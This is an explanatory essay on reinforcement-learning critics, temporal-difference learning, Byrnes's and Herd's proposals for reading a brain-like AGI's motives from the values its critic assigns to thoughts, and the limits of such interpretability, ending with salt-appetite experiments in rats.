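# Reading an agent's motives from the values its critic assigns to thoughts

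## Critics, world models and the value of a thought

In reinforcement learning, an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that marks the result as good or bad, and adjusts. Many such systems contain a critic, a component that estimates how well things will go from the current point on. Some AI safety researchers expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly a person's breadth of competence, may one day run on learning methods like those a brain uses within a single lifetime. They call this hypothetical machine brain-like AGI, and they have proposed that an observer could read its critic's scores to learn its motives. Understanding the proposal requires some idea of what a critic computes, and of what it could mean for a critic to score a thought rather than, say, a chess position.

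### Reward and value

An agent, in this literature, is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. At each step it receives a reward, which is a single number. A programmer decides what earns reward in a machine, and evolution shaped what earns it in animals. Reward reflects only the current step, so it is a poor guide on its own. A robot that gets a point for each piece of rubbish it collects gets nothing for rolling down the corridor to a room full of rubbish, even though that is the right move.

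The value function, V, fills the gap. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

V(state) = the expected sum of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ is the reward on the step after, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the value now. V is the expected value of this sum if the agent keeps behaving as it does now, so a weak player's V for a winning chess position can be low and still correct. A critic learns to estimate V, and its estimate may be wrong.

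The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, uses a drive home from work to show how a critic learns. The driver predicts the minutes remaining, so minutes serve as the reward, and there is no discounting. When he leaves the highway, he expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later he is stuck behind a slow truck and expects another 10. He gets home 13 minutes after that, 23 minutes after leaving the highway.

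One way to learn is to wait for the outcome. The estimate at the exit was 15, the truth was 23, the error is 8, and a learner that corrects half of each error raises the estimate to 19. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. It treats the next estimate as a stand-in for the outcome and computes the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Behind the truck, δ = 10 + 10 − 15 = 5. The estimate for the highway exit rises by half of that, to 17.5, while the driver is still behind the truck. The two remaining legs produce errors of 3 and 0, so the three errors add up to the full error of 8. The sum is exact only if the estimates stay fixed during the trip. In a 1988 paper, Sutton traced the method's earliest well-known use to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier one.

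A critic that learns this way is trained largely on its own later estimates. Its score for a state is a forecast based on other forecasts, which actual rewards only occasionally correct.

### Actor, critic and model

In an actor-critic system, the critic estimates values and a second learned part, the actor, chooses what to do. The temporal-difference error trains both. Suppose an agent is at a fork where the left path leads to a place worth 8 and the right path to a place worth 2. The actor picks each path half the time, so the critic's estimate for the fork has settled at 5. The agent goes left. No reward arrives on the way, and with γ = 1 the error is 0 + 8 − 5 = +3. This positive error makes the actor more likely to choose left at this fork and raises the critic's estimate for the fork. Going right gives an error of −3 and the opposite adjustments. As the actor comes to favour the left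 path, the fork's estimated value climbs towards 8, the error from going left shrinks to zero, and learning there stops. Every improvement in the actor changes what the critic should predict, so the critic has to keep adjusting its estimates as the actor improves.

An agent built only from these two parts is model-free. It has stored values and habits but can't work out what would happen if it did something new. A model-based agent also learns a model of its world, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and reward. The agent can use the model to try out a course of action without performing it. It runs the model forward a few steps, adds up the predicted rewards, and has the critic score the last imagined state. With γ = 0.9 again, a plan that earns nothing for two steps and ends in a state worth 10 scores 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. A plan that earns 4 at once and then reaches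 a state worth 3 scores 4 + 0.9 × 3 = 6.7, so the agent chooses the first plan. A good chess player does something similar when she looks a few moves ahead and then judges the resulting position by feel.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

Part of this machinery has a well-known counterpart in the brain. The Transmitter's *What is intelligence* recounts experiments in which Wolfram Schultz's group recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that received a treat after a visual cue. Once the monkeys had learned the association, the extra dopamine came with the cue instead of the treat. When the experimenters withheld the treat after the cue, the neurons' firing fell below its background rate. Peter Dayan and Read Montague recognised the pattern as a temporal-difference error.

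If the treat is worth 1 and γ = 1, its arrival before learning gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, because nothing predicts it. After learning, the cue raises the expected value from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 occurs at the cue. The treat now gives δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A missing treat gives δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which is the dip.

Neuroscientists widely accept this resemblance, at least for some dopamine neurons. It supports the idea that brains learn something like a value function, but it does not show what that function takes as input, which is the subject of a more speculative theory.

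### Byrnes's picture of the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has built an account of human motivation from these parts. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain by whether each region learns from scratch, meaning that its output starts as useless noise and becomes helpful only through experience. The regions that do, which he calls the Learning Subsystem, make up more than nine tenths of the human brain by volume and include the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. It contains species-specific circuits that the genome lays down, and supplies the rewards. On his account, a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to seek status in large part because different innate circuits reward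 similar learning machinery for different things.

The genome can wire a mouse to run from an expanding dark blob overhead because an innate visual area in the brainstem can detect such a blob. It cannot do this for debt, popularity or soy sauce, because these are concepts in Byrnes's sense, learned variables in a person's world model, and the genome cannot fix in advance which neurons will carry them. Yet people feel dread at the thought of debt, so something must connect the learned concept to the innate reaction.

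Byrnes proposes that the brain contains hundreds or perhaps thousands of small learned predictors, which he calls thought assessors. Each takes in activity from the world model and learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as salivation, goosebumps or a stress hormone. The critic is the thought assessor that predicts overall goodness.

In rough outline, a cycle begins when the cortex, which on this account serves as both actor and world model, selects a thought. A thought is some combination of concepts, and may be a perception, a memory, a plan or a mixture. The senses limit the choice (nobody can decide to see a cat that is not on the desk), but many thoughts remain possible. The assessors turn the thought into a list of predictions. The Steering Subsystem combines the list with its own information about pain, hunger and so on, and evaluates the thought as a whole.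 This evaluation determines whether the thought stays, and also trains the cortex and the critic.

Often the Steering Subsystem passes the critic's guess through unchanged. Byrnes gives the example of a man who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater. During the thirty seconds on the stairs, nothing pleasant has happened yet, and no innate circuit can detect that he will soon have a sweater, so the critic's guess is what keeps him walking. Once the sweater is on, warmth and touch trigger innate circuits, and their output replaces the guess and corrects it. Byrnes thinks this makes the brain's critic different from the one in textbooks. He suspects that it predicts something close to the next such correction, whereas a textbook critic predicts the sum of all later rewards. He notes that a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for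 twenty. For an agent that receives a single reward at the end of a game, the two definitions are equivalent.

Byrnes regards it as nearly obvious that the brain does model-based reinforcement learning, by which he means only that people have expectations about the world, use them in making decisions, and learn not to repeat what hurt. Few would dispute that. The array of thought assessors, their location in the brain and the single verdict on each thought are his hypotheses, and he doesn't claim to have decisive proof of them. A sympathetic researcher writing in the magazine Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and lists some evidence in its favour. A 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, about where Byrnes would put the innate complexity.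 Fruit flies have some twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to separate compartments of a learning centre. The fly result is stronger evidence because it shows a brain with many parallel teaching signals, whereas the cell counts would fit almost any theory in which those regions do many different innate jobs. Neither finding shows that a mammal's brain contains one signal that determines what happens to each thought.

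Byrnes doubts that large language models will scale to general intelligence and expects AI developers to converge on a brain-like design. As the Asterisk essay points out, many AI researchers think a language model may need neither continual learning nor a separate world model, and if they are right, Byrnes's theory has much less to offer AI safety.

### What Byrnes means by valence

In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023), Byrnes calls the brain's assessment of a thought "valence" and defines it by its effects. When the signal is positive, the current thought persists, grows stronger and may lead to action. When it is negative, the brain drops the thought and searches, partly at random, for another. The signal behaves partly like a reward, since innate circuits can set it directly (pain makes it negative), and partly like a value function, since it can be positive now because of something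 expected later.

Valence in this sense belongs to thoughts, not activities themselves. For someone with mixed feelings about the gym, the thought "I will go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution" may have positive valence, and the thought "I will go to that loud, cold, smelly gym" may have negative valence.

Valence also differs from pleasantness. The man may find climbing the stairs for a sweater a chore, but the thought that gets him to do it has positive valence. Conversely, someone working on an equation may think of subtracting 3 from both sides, see that it won't help and move on. That thought had negative valence but wasn't unpleasant. Neuroscientists make a related distinction between wanting and liking. Byrnes also distinguishes real valence, the signal that keeps or drops a thought, from the valence people imagine when they think about how they would feel in some situation,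 which is part of the thought's content. Confusing the two could mislead anyone trying to measure the signal, since a person can picture being furious while feeling only mildly annoyed.

Byrnes says it should seem almost a tautology that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. If someone went through with a dreaded task, some motive, even the wish to get it over with, must have made the total valence positive. Behaviour alone therefore cannot refute the claim. The further claim that one physical signal plays the role of valence could be false, and Byrnes accepts that someone may dispute it.

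Psychologists use "valence" differently. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, surveys the science of emotion, where valence is the good or bad side of an affective state such as pain, grief, joy or a low mood. Researchers in that field separate it from arousal, the bodily activation that is low in contentment and depression and high in joy and terror. Their notion overlaps with Byrnes's, since on Carruthers's account too, valence helps people choose among imagined options, and the gap between expected and felt valence drives learning. But a hiker who runs from a bear is in a state of strongly negative valence in the psychologists' sense, while the thought "I am getting to the car" has positive valence in Byrnes's. Carruthers also reports that largely distinct brain networks process good and bad, so the two can be compared but don't lie on a single line through zero. This fits poorly with Byrnes's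 single signed number, though he can reply that his signal is the last step of a calculation whose inputs may be entirely separate. From here on, "valence" has Byrnes's meaning.

### A linear critic

The simplest critic that can score a thought is a weighted sum:

V = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Each i is a concept in the world model, xᵢ measures how active that concept is in the present thought, and wᵢ is the value the critic has learned to attach to it. The two thoughts about the gym might look like this, with invented numbers:

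| Concept | Learned value w | Activity x, thinking of the resolution | Activity x, thinking of the noise and smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| the gym | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| keeping a resolution | +4 | 1 | 0 |
| noise, cold and smell | −5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| **Total V** | | **+4** | **−4** |

The weights are the same in both columns. Only the person's attention has moved, and the total has changed sign.

The weights come from experience. The textbook chapter *On-policy Prediction with Approximation* gives the general rule: change each weight in proportion to the error and to how strongly the estimate depends on that weight. In a linear critic that dependence is just xᵢ, so with the temporal-difference error the rule becomes

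change in wᵢ = α × δ × xᵢ

where α is a small step size. Suppose a friend drags the reluctant person to the gym while the second thought is in mind, and the visit turns out to be worth +2. The error is 2 − (−4) = 6. With α = 0.1, the value of the gym rises from 1 to 1.6 and the value of noise, cold and smell rises from −5 to −4.4. The resolution, which was not in mind, keeps its +4. Noise has gained as much as the gym has, although it probably did nothing to make the visit good. The rule credits whatever was active, in proportion to its activity, and has no other information about causes.

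Attaching values to concepts also answers an old objection to temporal-difference learning as a theory of human foresight. In a textbook agent, value moves back from a reward by one step per attempt. If a step in the brain lasts about 0.3 seconds, a person would need roughly ten million holidays before they could look forward to one a month ahead. Byrnes replies that some concepts stay active over long stretches. "I'm getting lunch" stays active from the bus ride to the first bite. In the linear critic, a single good lunch raises the weight on that concept, so V is already higher the next time the person boards the bus with lunch in mind.

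Because the formula adds its terms, each product wᵢxᵢ is exactly concept i's share of the score. An observer who knew each concept's weight, activity and meaning could therefore explain why a thought scored as it did. Byrnes's theory does not require a critic this simple. The critics in modern AI systems are usually deep neural networks, in which the shares do not separate as cleanly, and experiments would have to establish whether animals add up values in this way.

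## The proposal to read motives from a critic

The proposal is to read the value that a brain-like AGI's critic assigns to each concept, in order to learn what the AGI wants before it acts. The argument for it has four steps.

An agent can want only what its world model represents. A person can like football because she has a concept of it, but she can't like or plan to bring about something she has never conceived of, even if she would enjoy it if she encountered it. Byrnes made this point to a reader who had suggested that someone fond of two species of cat must already like a similar third species he has never heard of. Byrnes answered that the man neither likes nor dislikes the third species, though he would like it if he thought of it. This limits the search for an agent's motives to concepts it already has, and it means that a complete list of what the agent wants today could leave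 out something it starts wanting next week.

Learning then attaches value to those concepts, a step called credit assignment. This step credits whatever the person had in mind, so a woman who wins a prize may come to place more value on her hard work or on the lucky underwear she wore that day.

The scores then decide which plans survive. Byrnes stresses that an agent of this kind picks the plan its assessors currently score highest, which may not be the plan that would bring it the most reward. The agent may even know that the two differ, as a person can know that cocaine would feel intense and still have no desire to try it. So even a programmer who wrote the reward function would not know what the agent wants.

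The conclusion is that anyone who can read the critic's scores can read the agent's motives. This follows only if the observer knows what the concepts are and the critic's score determines most of what the agent does, and the earlier steps don't establish either condition.

### Herd's handle on values

Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of the brain's reward system, made the optimistic case in March 2023 in *Human preferences as RL critic values*. An actor is a complicated mess of representations and habits, but a critic takes in representations and returns one number. Herd reads that number as something like "I'll pursue what I'm currently thinking about", with a priority between 0 and 1. If it governs the agent's planning, and over time trains its habits too, developers can inspect and change the agent's motives in one place. Herd imagines prompting a young system to think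 about an aim such as human flourishing, then pressing a "set value to max" button that would raise the critic's weights on every concept active at the time. He calls this a handle for alignment, the task of getting an AI to pursue what people want.

Herd's evidence that brains work this way is good for simple cases. When a light predicts food only half the time, an animal releases about half as much dopamine at the light as it would for a guaranteed reward, and about half at the food. But most of the good data come from animals and from rewards a few seconds away. Herd says nobody has direct data on how the critic handles abstract ideas, so his suggestion that a person's love of freedom is the same kind of computation is an extrapolation. He adds that the scheme might work in a machine even if it is wrong about people, and I see no reason to dispute that.

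Dopamine responses also scale with recent experience. Four food pellets produce a large response in an animal that has never had more than four, but only about 40% of that response in one that has recently had ten. Herd concludes that people are not maximising any single quantity. Because of this scaling, the same reading may stand for different amounts of reward on different days, so it is safer for an observer to compare two thoughts at one moment than to compare one thought across months.

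Herd says his proposal would not settle what the system ought to value, how to decode or evoke the representations that feed the critic, or how to stop both values and representations from shifting later. The decoding problem makes the approach much less simple than promised. In game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, the actor and critic are two outputs of one shared network, so the critic's output is simple but its inputs are as hard to understand as the actor's. A high score also does not show whether the agent wants something for its own sake, because on Herd's account the critic also values useful subgoals, such as writing one function of a larger program. He sees no clear line between these and final goals.

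### The heroin objection

A commenter on Herd's post objected that heroin would greatly excite their reward system, but it would be wrong to say that they prefer heroin. The commenter attributed this to the actor, which had learned over a lifetime to avoid heroin, even though the critic would approve if the commenter ever tried it. Someone who studied only the reward circuitry would miss this learned avoidance. If the commenter became an addict, that change would also be stored in the actor.

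Herd replied that the critic is very much involved in staying away from heroin. A person who considers the drug may also think of withdrawal and of stealing to pay for the next dose. The critic gives those consequences strongly negative values, and the person decides by roughly summing the values. If the consequences never come to mind, the decision rests on the critic's forecast that the heroin will be wonderful. Herd granted that the actor controls a lot of behaviour, and that a habit may run without the critic. But the critic trained the actor, so he considered it still in charge "minus generalization errors". He expected an addict's new values to show up in both the actor and the critic, probably sooner in the critic.

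The objection conflates the innate circuits that supply reward with the critic that learns to predict it. Heroin would activate those circuits in almost anyone who took it. But in someone who has never taken it, the score the critic assigns to the thought of heroin depends on what that person has learned, and may well be low. The example is therefore a good argument against reading motives from a reward function, but a weak one against reading them from a learned critic. The commenter partly conceded this, saying that the critic's estimate might fairly represent how good things are according to the person at that moment, but doubted that it would help much with alignment.

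Part of the objection still holds, because habits that bypass the critic will not show up in its scores when they run. Herd's reply also makes the critic's score for heroin depend on whether withdrawal comes to mind, which is partly up to the actor, so no single score for heroin determines what the person will do. The commenter also compared innate rewards to a trail of breadcrumbs, which evolved because they lead a learner towards useful habits and not because they are worth having in themselves. Herd agreed that innate rewards guide early learning and said that a critic represents adult values only after a great deal of learning. A reading from a half-trained agent may therefore mostly reflect its innate rewards.

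Another commenter asked how a critic that can value an abstraction avoids rewarding itself for daydreams. Herd answered that an animal that spends the afternoon imagining fresh meat is very hungry by evening, so its critic learns to discount thoughts that have the marks of mere imagination. If this guess is right, an outcome may get a lower score when an agent merely imagines it at an observer's request than when the agent seriously plans to bring it about.

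### Thoughts, plans and concepts

An observer could be measuring the valence of the agent's present thought, of a plan, or of a single concept, and these measurements support different conclusions. Byrnes discusses all three in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* (2023).

The present thought's valence shifts with attention, as it did for the reluctant gym-goer. Byrnes describes a smoker who wants to quit. While he attends to the sensations he expects from smoking, the thought of a cigarette has positive valence and he will probably smoke. While he looks at himself from the outside, as someone with an urge he dislikes, the valence is negative and he won't. Both readings are correct, but their average would describe neither moment, and an observer who doesn't know what he is attending to can't tell why the valence changed.

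A plan is a thought whose valence directly affects action. Suppose a man likes the idea of eating a sandwich for dinner, then thinks of walking to a particular restaurant to eat one. The second thought contains the appealing idea, so it also has positive valence, and because he can act on it now, he may get up and go. An observer who can recognise the plan and read its valence can forecast fairly well what he will do. But the valence reflects only the plan as he currently pictures it. A plan with a terrible side effect can have positive valence if the side effect is not part of the thought, so the observer would want to see how the critic scores the plan under several descriptions.

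Futures that an agent dislikes are harder to detect. Byrnes accepts that an agent will often stop thinking about an outcome with negative valence instead of planning against it. He suggests that people get around this by thinking about the opposite outcome, such as the enemy's defeat instead of the enemy winning the war, which they can bear to think about for long enough to make plans. Someone who observed only the thoughts that lasted would therefore see many hopes but few of the fears behind them.

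An agent's answer about what it wants might mislead even if it is sincere, although asking would be easier than reading its motives from a critic. Byrnes's account of the smoker explains why. Saying "I'm going to quit" is itself an action with its own valence, which depends heavily on how the speaker will look to himself and his listener. Going without cigarettes is distant and has little influence on that valence, so he can sincerely say he will quit and still smoke the next day.

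### What a concept's valence means

Herd's button would change the value of a single concept, which in the linear model is the weight w. This value persists when the agent is thinking of something else, so it looks like a lasting fact about what the agent wants. Byrnes argues that it is not a judgement about any state of the world. If someone likes the moon, his brain has learned to raise the valence of a thought whenever the moon is part of it. This works as a rule of thumb that the more a plan or an imagined future involves the moon, the more likely it is to be worth pursuing. A person can meaningfully be for or against the plan or the future, but not the moon by itself.

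Byrnes and a friend tend to agree on specific questions of economic policy, even though the word "capitalism" has strongly negative associations for the friend and positive ones for Byrnes. They also disagree about what counts as capitalism, and the two disagreements mostly cancel out. An observer who saw only the value each of them assigns to "capitalism" would wrongly predict that they disagree about policy. The problem is worse for broad concepts. "Religion" covers ancient Shinto rituals and a Pope-themed trinket that Byrnes bought at a Vatican gift shop, and no single value is likely to suit both.

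The linear model also has trouble with thoughts about getting rid of something. Suppose a woman hates being in debt, and her critic assigns the concept of debt a value of −5. The thought "I will clear my debt this year" has to activate that concept, yet it appeals to her. Byrnes explains cases like this by saying that the thought also activates a separate concept. If "getting out of debt" has its own value of +9, and both concepts are fully active, the thought scores +4, which fits the linear model. But an observer who had found only the concept of debt would have predicted that she'd drop the thought.

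This defence makes the claim that valence is roughly linear very hard to test without some independent way of finding the concepts, because someone defending the model can add a new concept whenever the sum comes out wrong. Byrnes says he doesn't know the details, and that he wouldn't publish them if he did, because they would do much more to help people build AGI than to make it safe. That may be a responsible choice, but it leaves other researchers with little to check.

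### Ersatz interpretability

Byrnes's own version of the proposal is more modest. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and he thinks full interpretability would mean being able to look at any part of a learned model and understand what it does and why. He calls what thought assessors offer "ersatz interpretability", an inferior imitation.

The thought assessor for sweetness, for instance, in effect predicts whether a thought will lead to a sweet taste. On Byrnes's theory, the Steering Subsystem needs such predictions because it does not understand the thoughts themselves. A programmer could read the same outputs in a machine. She could also add outputs that serve only for monitoring and do not influence behaviour, and she could do this with any actor-critic system, brain-like or not. With a separate output for each drive, she could see which drives made a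 plan attractive.

Nobody has to label the world model, because the assessor can score a plan even if it consists of thousands of unnamed concepts. But the programmer can learn only about what she chose in advance to predict, so she learns nothing about a danger for which she never trained an output. The outputs she did train can also be ambiguous. An assessor that predicts eating might respond to a meal or merely to something that has accompanied meals in the past, and its output would not reveal which.

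Byrnes asks whether anyone could trust such a system when it reports that a very powerful AGI's plan almost certainly won't break human norms. He considers this essentially the same question as inner alignment, the problem of whether the values an agent has learned match the rewards that trained it. An assessor that has learned norms incorrectly would misdirect the agent and mislead the programmer in the same way. The readout is therefore least dependable when the assessor is wrong about norms, which is when the programmer most needs it.

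### Byrnes's doubts in 2026

In January 2026, Byrnes announced a revision of his series in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He had met a number of people who thought interpretability was a silver bullet for brain-like AGI, and he added a passage raising four doubts to dissuade them.

Some entries in a world model may be impossible to put into words. Byrnes's example is a charismatic salesperson, who relies on thousands of learned rules that neither she nor anyone else could easily describe. He also points out that an agent's own intentions may be especially hard to find. Researchers can look for the concept of a cat by showing the system pictures of cats and seeing which units respond, but they have no picture of the system's own plan to show it.

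The number of entries is also a problem. In a separate exchange, Byrnes imagined a world model with 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion links between them, one of which records that a certain brand of tyre often goes with a certain style of hubcap. A plan would be a list of a few thousand node numbers. He asked how anyone would work out from the list whether the plan would kill 200 million people. The other participant had suggested running the plan forward inside the world model and checking the result before letting the agent act, but the model's forecast would be another list of unlabelled nodes, so it would also be hard to read. The critic might shorten the work, since an observer could start with the concepts that carry the largest values, but this fails if a plan's appeal comes from thousands of small contributions.

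A brain-like AGI would also keep learning as it ran, which would change both its world model and its critic's values. Byrnes estimates that a person consults and edits her world model about five times a second. A machine that did so around the clock would make about 432,000 edits a day, so someone would have to keep checking whether earlier labels still applied.

The last doubt is that a firm that keeps pausing its AGI for inspection may lose to a more careless competitor that lets its system run at full speed. Because this doubt rests on incentives, binding rules for every firm would weaken it, but Byrnes doesn't count on such rules. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), he works from a scenario in which attempts to pause AI have already failed and rival groups are at most a year or two behind, perhaps only months.

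These doubts apply most to Herd's version, which needs names for the concepts and has to keep them current. Monitoring outputs avoid much of the labelling and can run without stopping the agent. Byrnes also accepts interpretability as one part of a plan, and in the July notes he describes a specific use for it. He wants an AGI to respond to people's feelings somewhat as humans do, which requires concepts for human emotions that the programmers can identify. They could build an AGI that has such emotions itself, or design the concepts by hand. He currently leans towards letting the AGI learn about people by observation, for instance from videos, and then having programmers find and label the relevant concepts.

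Continual learning complicates even this smaller task, a problem Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose some system labels events as good or bad, honest or dishonest, and the assessors learn from the labels. If the assessors keep learning, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If they stop, the world and the AGI's understanding of it will change, and the old values will no longer mean what they did. Byrnes finds both outcomes intuitively unacceptable, but he tentatively thinks the assessors will mostly have to keep learning, as people's do.

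## Salt-starved rats and what a valence signal measures

Suppose an observer found a signal that rose whenever an agent thought of chocolate. The signal might mean that the agent is about to go and get some, that it would enjoy eating some, or only that chocolate was rewarding in the past. These usually occur together, so ordinary behaviour wouldn't show which of them the signal tracked. Most of the evidence that they can occur separately comes from experiments on rats, the best known of which used a metal lever and very salty water.

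### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted twelve rats with mouth tubes and put them in a chamber where levers slid out of the walls. One lever came out with a sound, followed by a pulse of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. Rats will not usually drink anything that salty, so the tubes delivered it directly into their mouths. A second lever, with its own sound, was followed by a sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. The liquids arrived regardless of what the rats did. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

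After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage. The rats had never been in this state before, because laboratory food contains plenty of salt. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers again, but without any liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went to it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. The sugar lever was about as attractive as before and the third lever still drew almost no interest, so the drugs had not simply made the rats keener on levers in general. Five days later, with their sodium back to normal, the rats found the salt lever partly repellent again, although they had not tasted the 9% solution since the day of the test.

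Twelve rats is a small sample, but essentially all of them reversed their behaviour, so the result doesn't depend on delicate statistics. The brain measurements are weaker evidence, because they come from 21 other rats spread over four conditions. In these rats, Robinson and Berridge counted neurons containing Fos, a protein that many neurons produce after they have been active. Rats that saw the salt lever while short of salt had about 1,700% more Fos than untreated rats in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region central to motivation, and over 450% more in the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons. Salt need alone produced smaller increases in fewer regions. The increase in the orbitofrontal cortex, which the paper's summary lists with the others, was not statistically significant.

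An earlier experiment from the same laboratory came closer to a valence readout. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes recordings from the ventral pallidum, which carries much of the reward circuits' output. In rats with normal sodium, neurons there fired strongly at a tone that predicted sugar but not at one that predicted salt. Once the rats were short of salt, the neurons fired at least as strongly at the salt tone as at the sugar tone, even before the rats had tasted salt while deprived. An observer recording from these neurons could therefore have seen the change as soon as the tone sounded. However, a neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero, so the recording might not have shown whether a rat hated the tone or ignored it.

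### What a critic trained on past rewards would predict

The temporal-difference rule gives the wrong prediction here. Suppose the salty squirt is worth −5 and there is no discounting. By the end of training, the critic's value for the salt lever has settled at about −5. The injections don't change that value, and the rule can't change it until the rat has new experience with the lever. So when the lever first appears after the injections, its value is still about −5, and under the rule the rat should back away.

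Seeing the lever without the liquid would help only a little. The first such trial gives an error of 0 − (−5) = 5, which raises the value to −4.5 if the step size is 0.1. Ten trials bring it to about −1.7. The value can approach zero but never pass it, so a rat might lose its fear of the lever but wouldn't start to want it. For the value to become positive, the rat has to taste salt in its new state and find it good. If the taste is now worth +5, the value first rises above zero after the seventh tasting, but the real rats wanted the lever before they had tasted any salt in that state.

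Giving the critic information about the body's sodium level would not be enough either. Salt shortage had never occurred during training, so the critic could not have learned how a shortage should change the lever's value. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats remembered that the lever predicted a salty taste and reassessed what that taste was worth to them. Experiments with devalued food show that stored values can also fail to change when an animal's needs do.

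### Adjusting a value when it is used

Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that a cue's pull depends on the animal's bodily state as well as on what it has learned, according to the historical account in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018). Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. They leave the learned value as it is and add a factor, κ (kappa), for the current state of the body:

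wanting(now) = f(r, κ) + γV(next)

Here r is the learned value of the reward that goes with the cue, and V(next) is the ordinary learned value of whatever comes afterwards. κ is a positive number that equals 1 if the body is in the same state as during training. For most changes in appetite, f multiplies, so f = κr. If something bad becomes good or the reverse, f adds, so f = r + log κ, with a natural logarithm. In their simulation, an unpleasant cue has a learned value of −1.3. With nothing further to come, the two versions give:

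| κ | Multiplying: κ × (−1.3) | Adding: −1.3 + log κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
| 5 | −6.5 | +0.3 |

Multiplying only makes the cue more repellent, whereas adding makes it attractive once κ exceeds about 3.7. A negative multiplier would also change the sign, but it would reverse the order of preference, so the most disgusting of three salt solutions would become the most desirable. Each appetite has its own κ, so a shortage of salt need not affect the sugar lever.

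This describes the result more than it explains it. Zhang and colleagues add or multiply depending on whether the sign changes, and neither formula specifies how large κ should be or explains how the brain knows that a particular lever is connected to salt.

Other models have no separate quantity for wanting. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) adds a drive function to an ordinary reinforcement learner. The function measures how far the body is from its ideal state, so salt can be more rewarding to an animal that lacks it. In *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020), bodily state likewise changes the utility of salt, and a model with separate values for separate rewards also reproduces the salt result. A drive function explains why salt tastes good to a rat that needs it, but to explain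 why the rat approaches the lever before tasting anything, a model also needs a way for the expected taste to affect the lever's value.

### Byrnes's reading of the experiment

In Byrnes's theory, innate circuits register the need for salt, while the learned cortex holds the knowledge that this lever means salt. The innate circuits must therefore detect that the rat is thinking about salt, and Byrnes's original 2020 post considers three ways they might do it.

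The cortex might constantly predict all its sensory inputs, in which case the innate circuits could use its prediction for salt. Byrnes thought the brain might well do this but had found no independent evidence for it. The innate circuits might instead reward the cortex for sending a signal whenever the rat tastes salt, but the rat could then learn to send the signal whenever it needed salt, whatever it was thinking about. Byrnes preferred the idea of a separate learner, an early version of his thought assessor. Real salt on the tongue would train this learner to recognize the patterns of cortical activity that tend to come just before it. The same patterns recur when the rat merely expects or imagines salt, so the learner would respond then too.

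Byrnes also considered whether the rat could run an imagined taste of salt through its actual reward function, as AlphaZero can check an imagined game against the rules. He thought this unrealistic because an animal's reward depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and calculations in several brain regions, and he couldn't see how a brain would compute all of that for an imagined taste.

Byrnes has since marked the 2020 post as deprecated because it contains many mistakes, and he refers readers to his *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). He keeps the central idea that the relevant thought assessors make the same prediction before and after the injections, roughly that salt is about to arrive, but that the Steering Subsystem responds to it with positive valence only after them. He says he isn't sure of this. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at times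 while growing up and eaten slightly salty food then, and their critics could have generalised from that experience. He considers this less likely but worth checking.

If his main account is right, the experiment suggests that the critic alone is not enough to read an agent's motives. The critic had learned from disgusting salt, so its estimate for the lever was presumably still low when the rats ran towards it, and an innate response outweighed that estimate. To predict what the rats would do, an observer would have needed either the final valence or both the assessors' predictions and the Steering Subsystem's rule for responding to them when the body lacks salt. That rule is hard to find in a rat, but in a machine a programmer would have written it and could look it up.

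### Wanting without liking

Researchers measure how much a rat enjoys a taste by filming its facial and bodily reactions and counting them in slow motion. Rats stick their tongues out sideways and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape, shake their heads and flail when they taste something disgusting. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, call what these reactions measure "liking" and distinguish it from "wanting", which shows in approach and effort, and from learning. The reactions don't prove that the rat feels anything, so "liking" here means the reactions and whatever brain process produces them.

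In the salt experiment, liking and wanting rose together. The solution produced about forty times as many liking reactions on the test day as on any earlier day, and less than half as many disgust reactions. Over 80% of the rats made liking faces at the lever before they had tasted anything. The experiment therefore separates wanting from past reward but not from liking.

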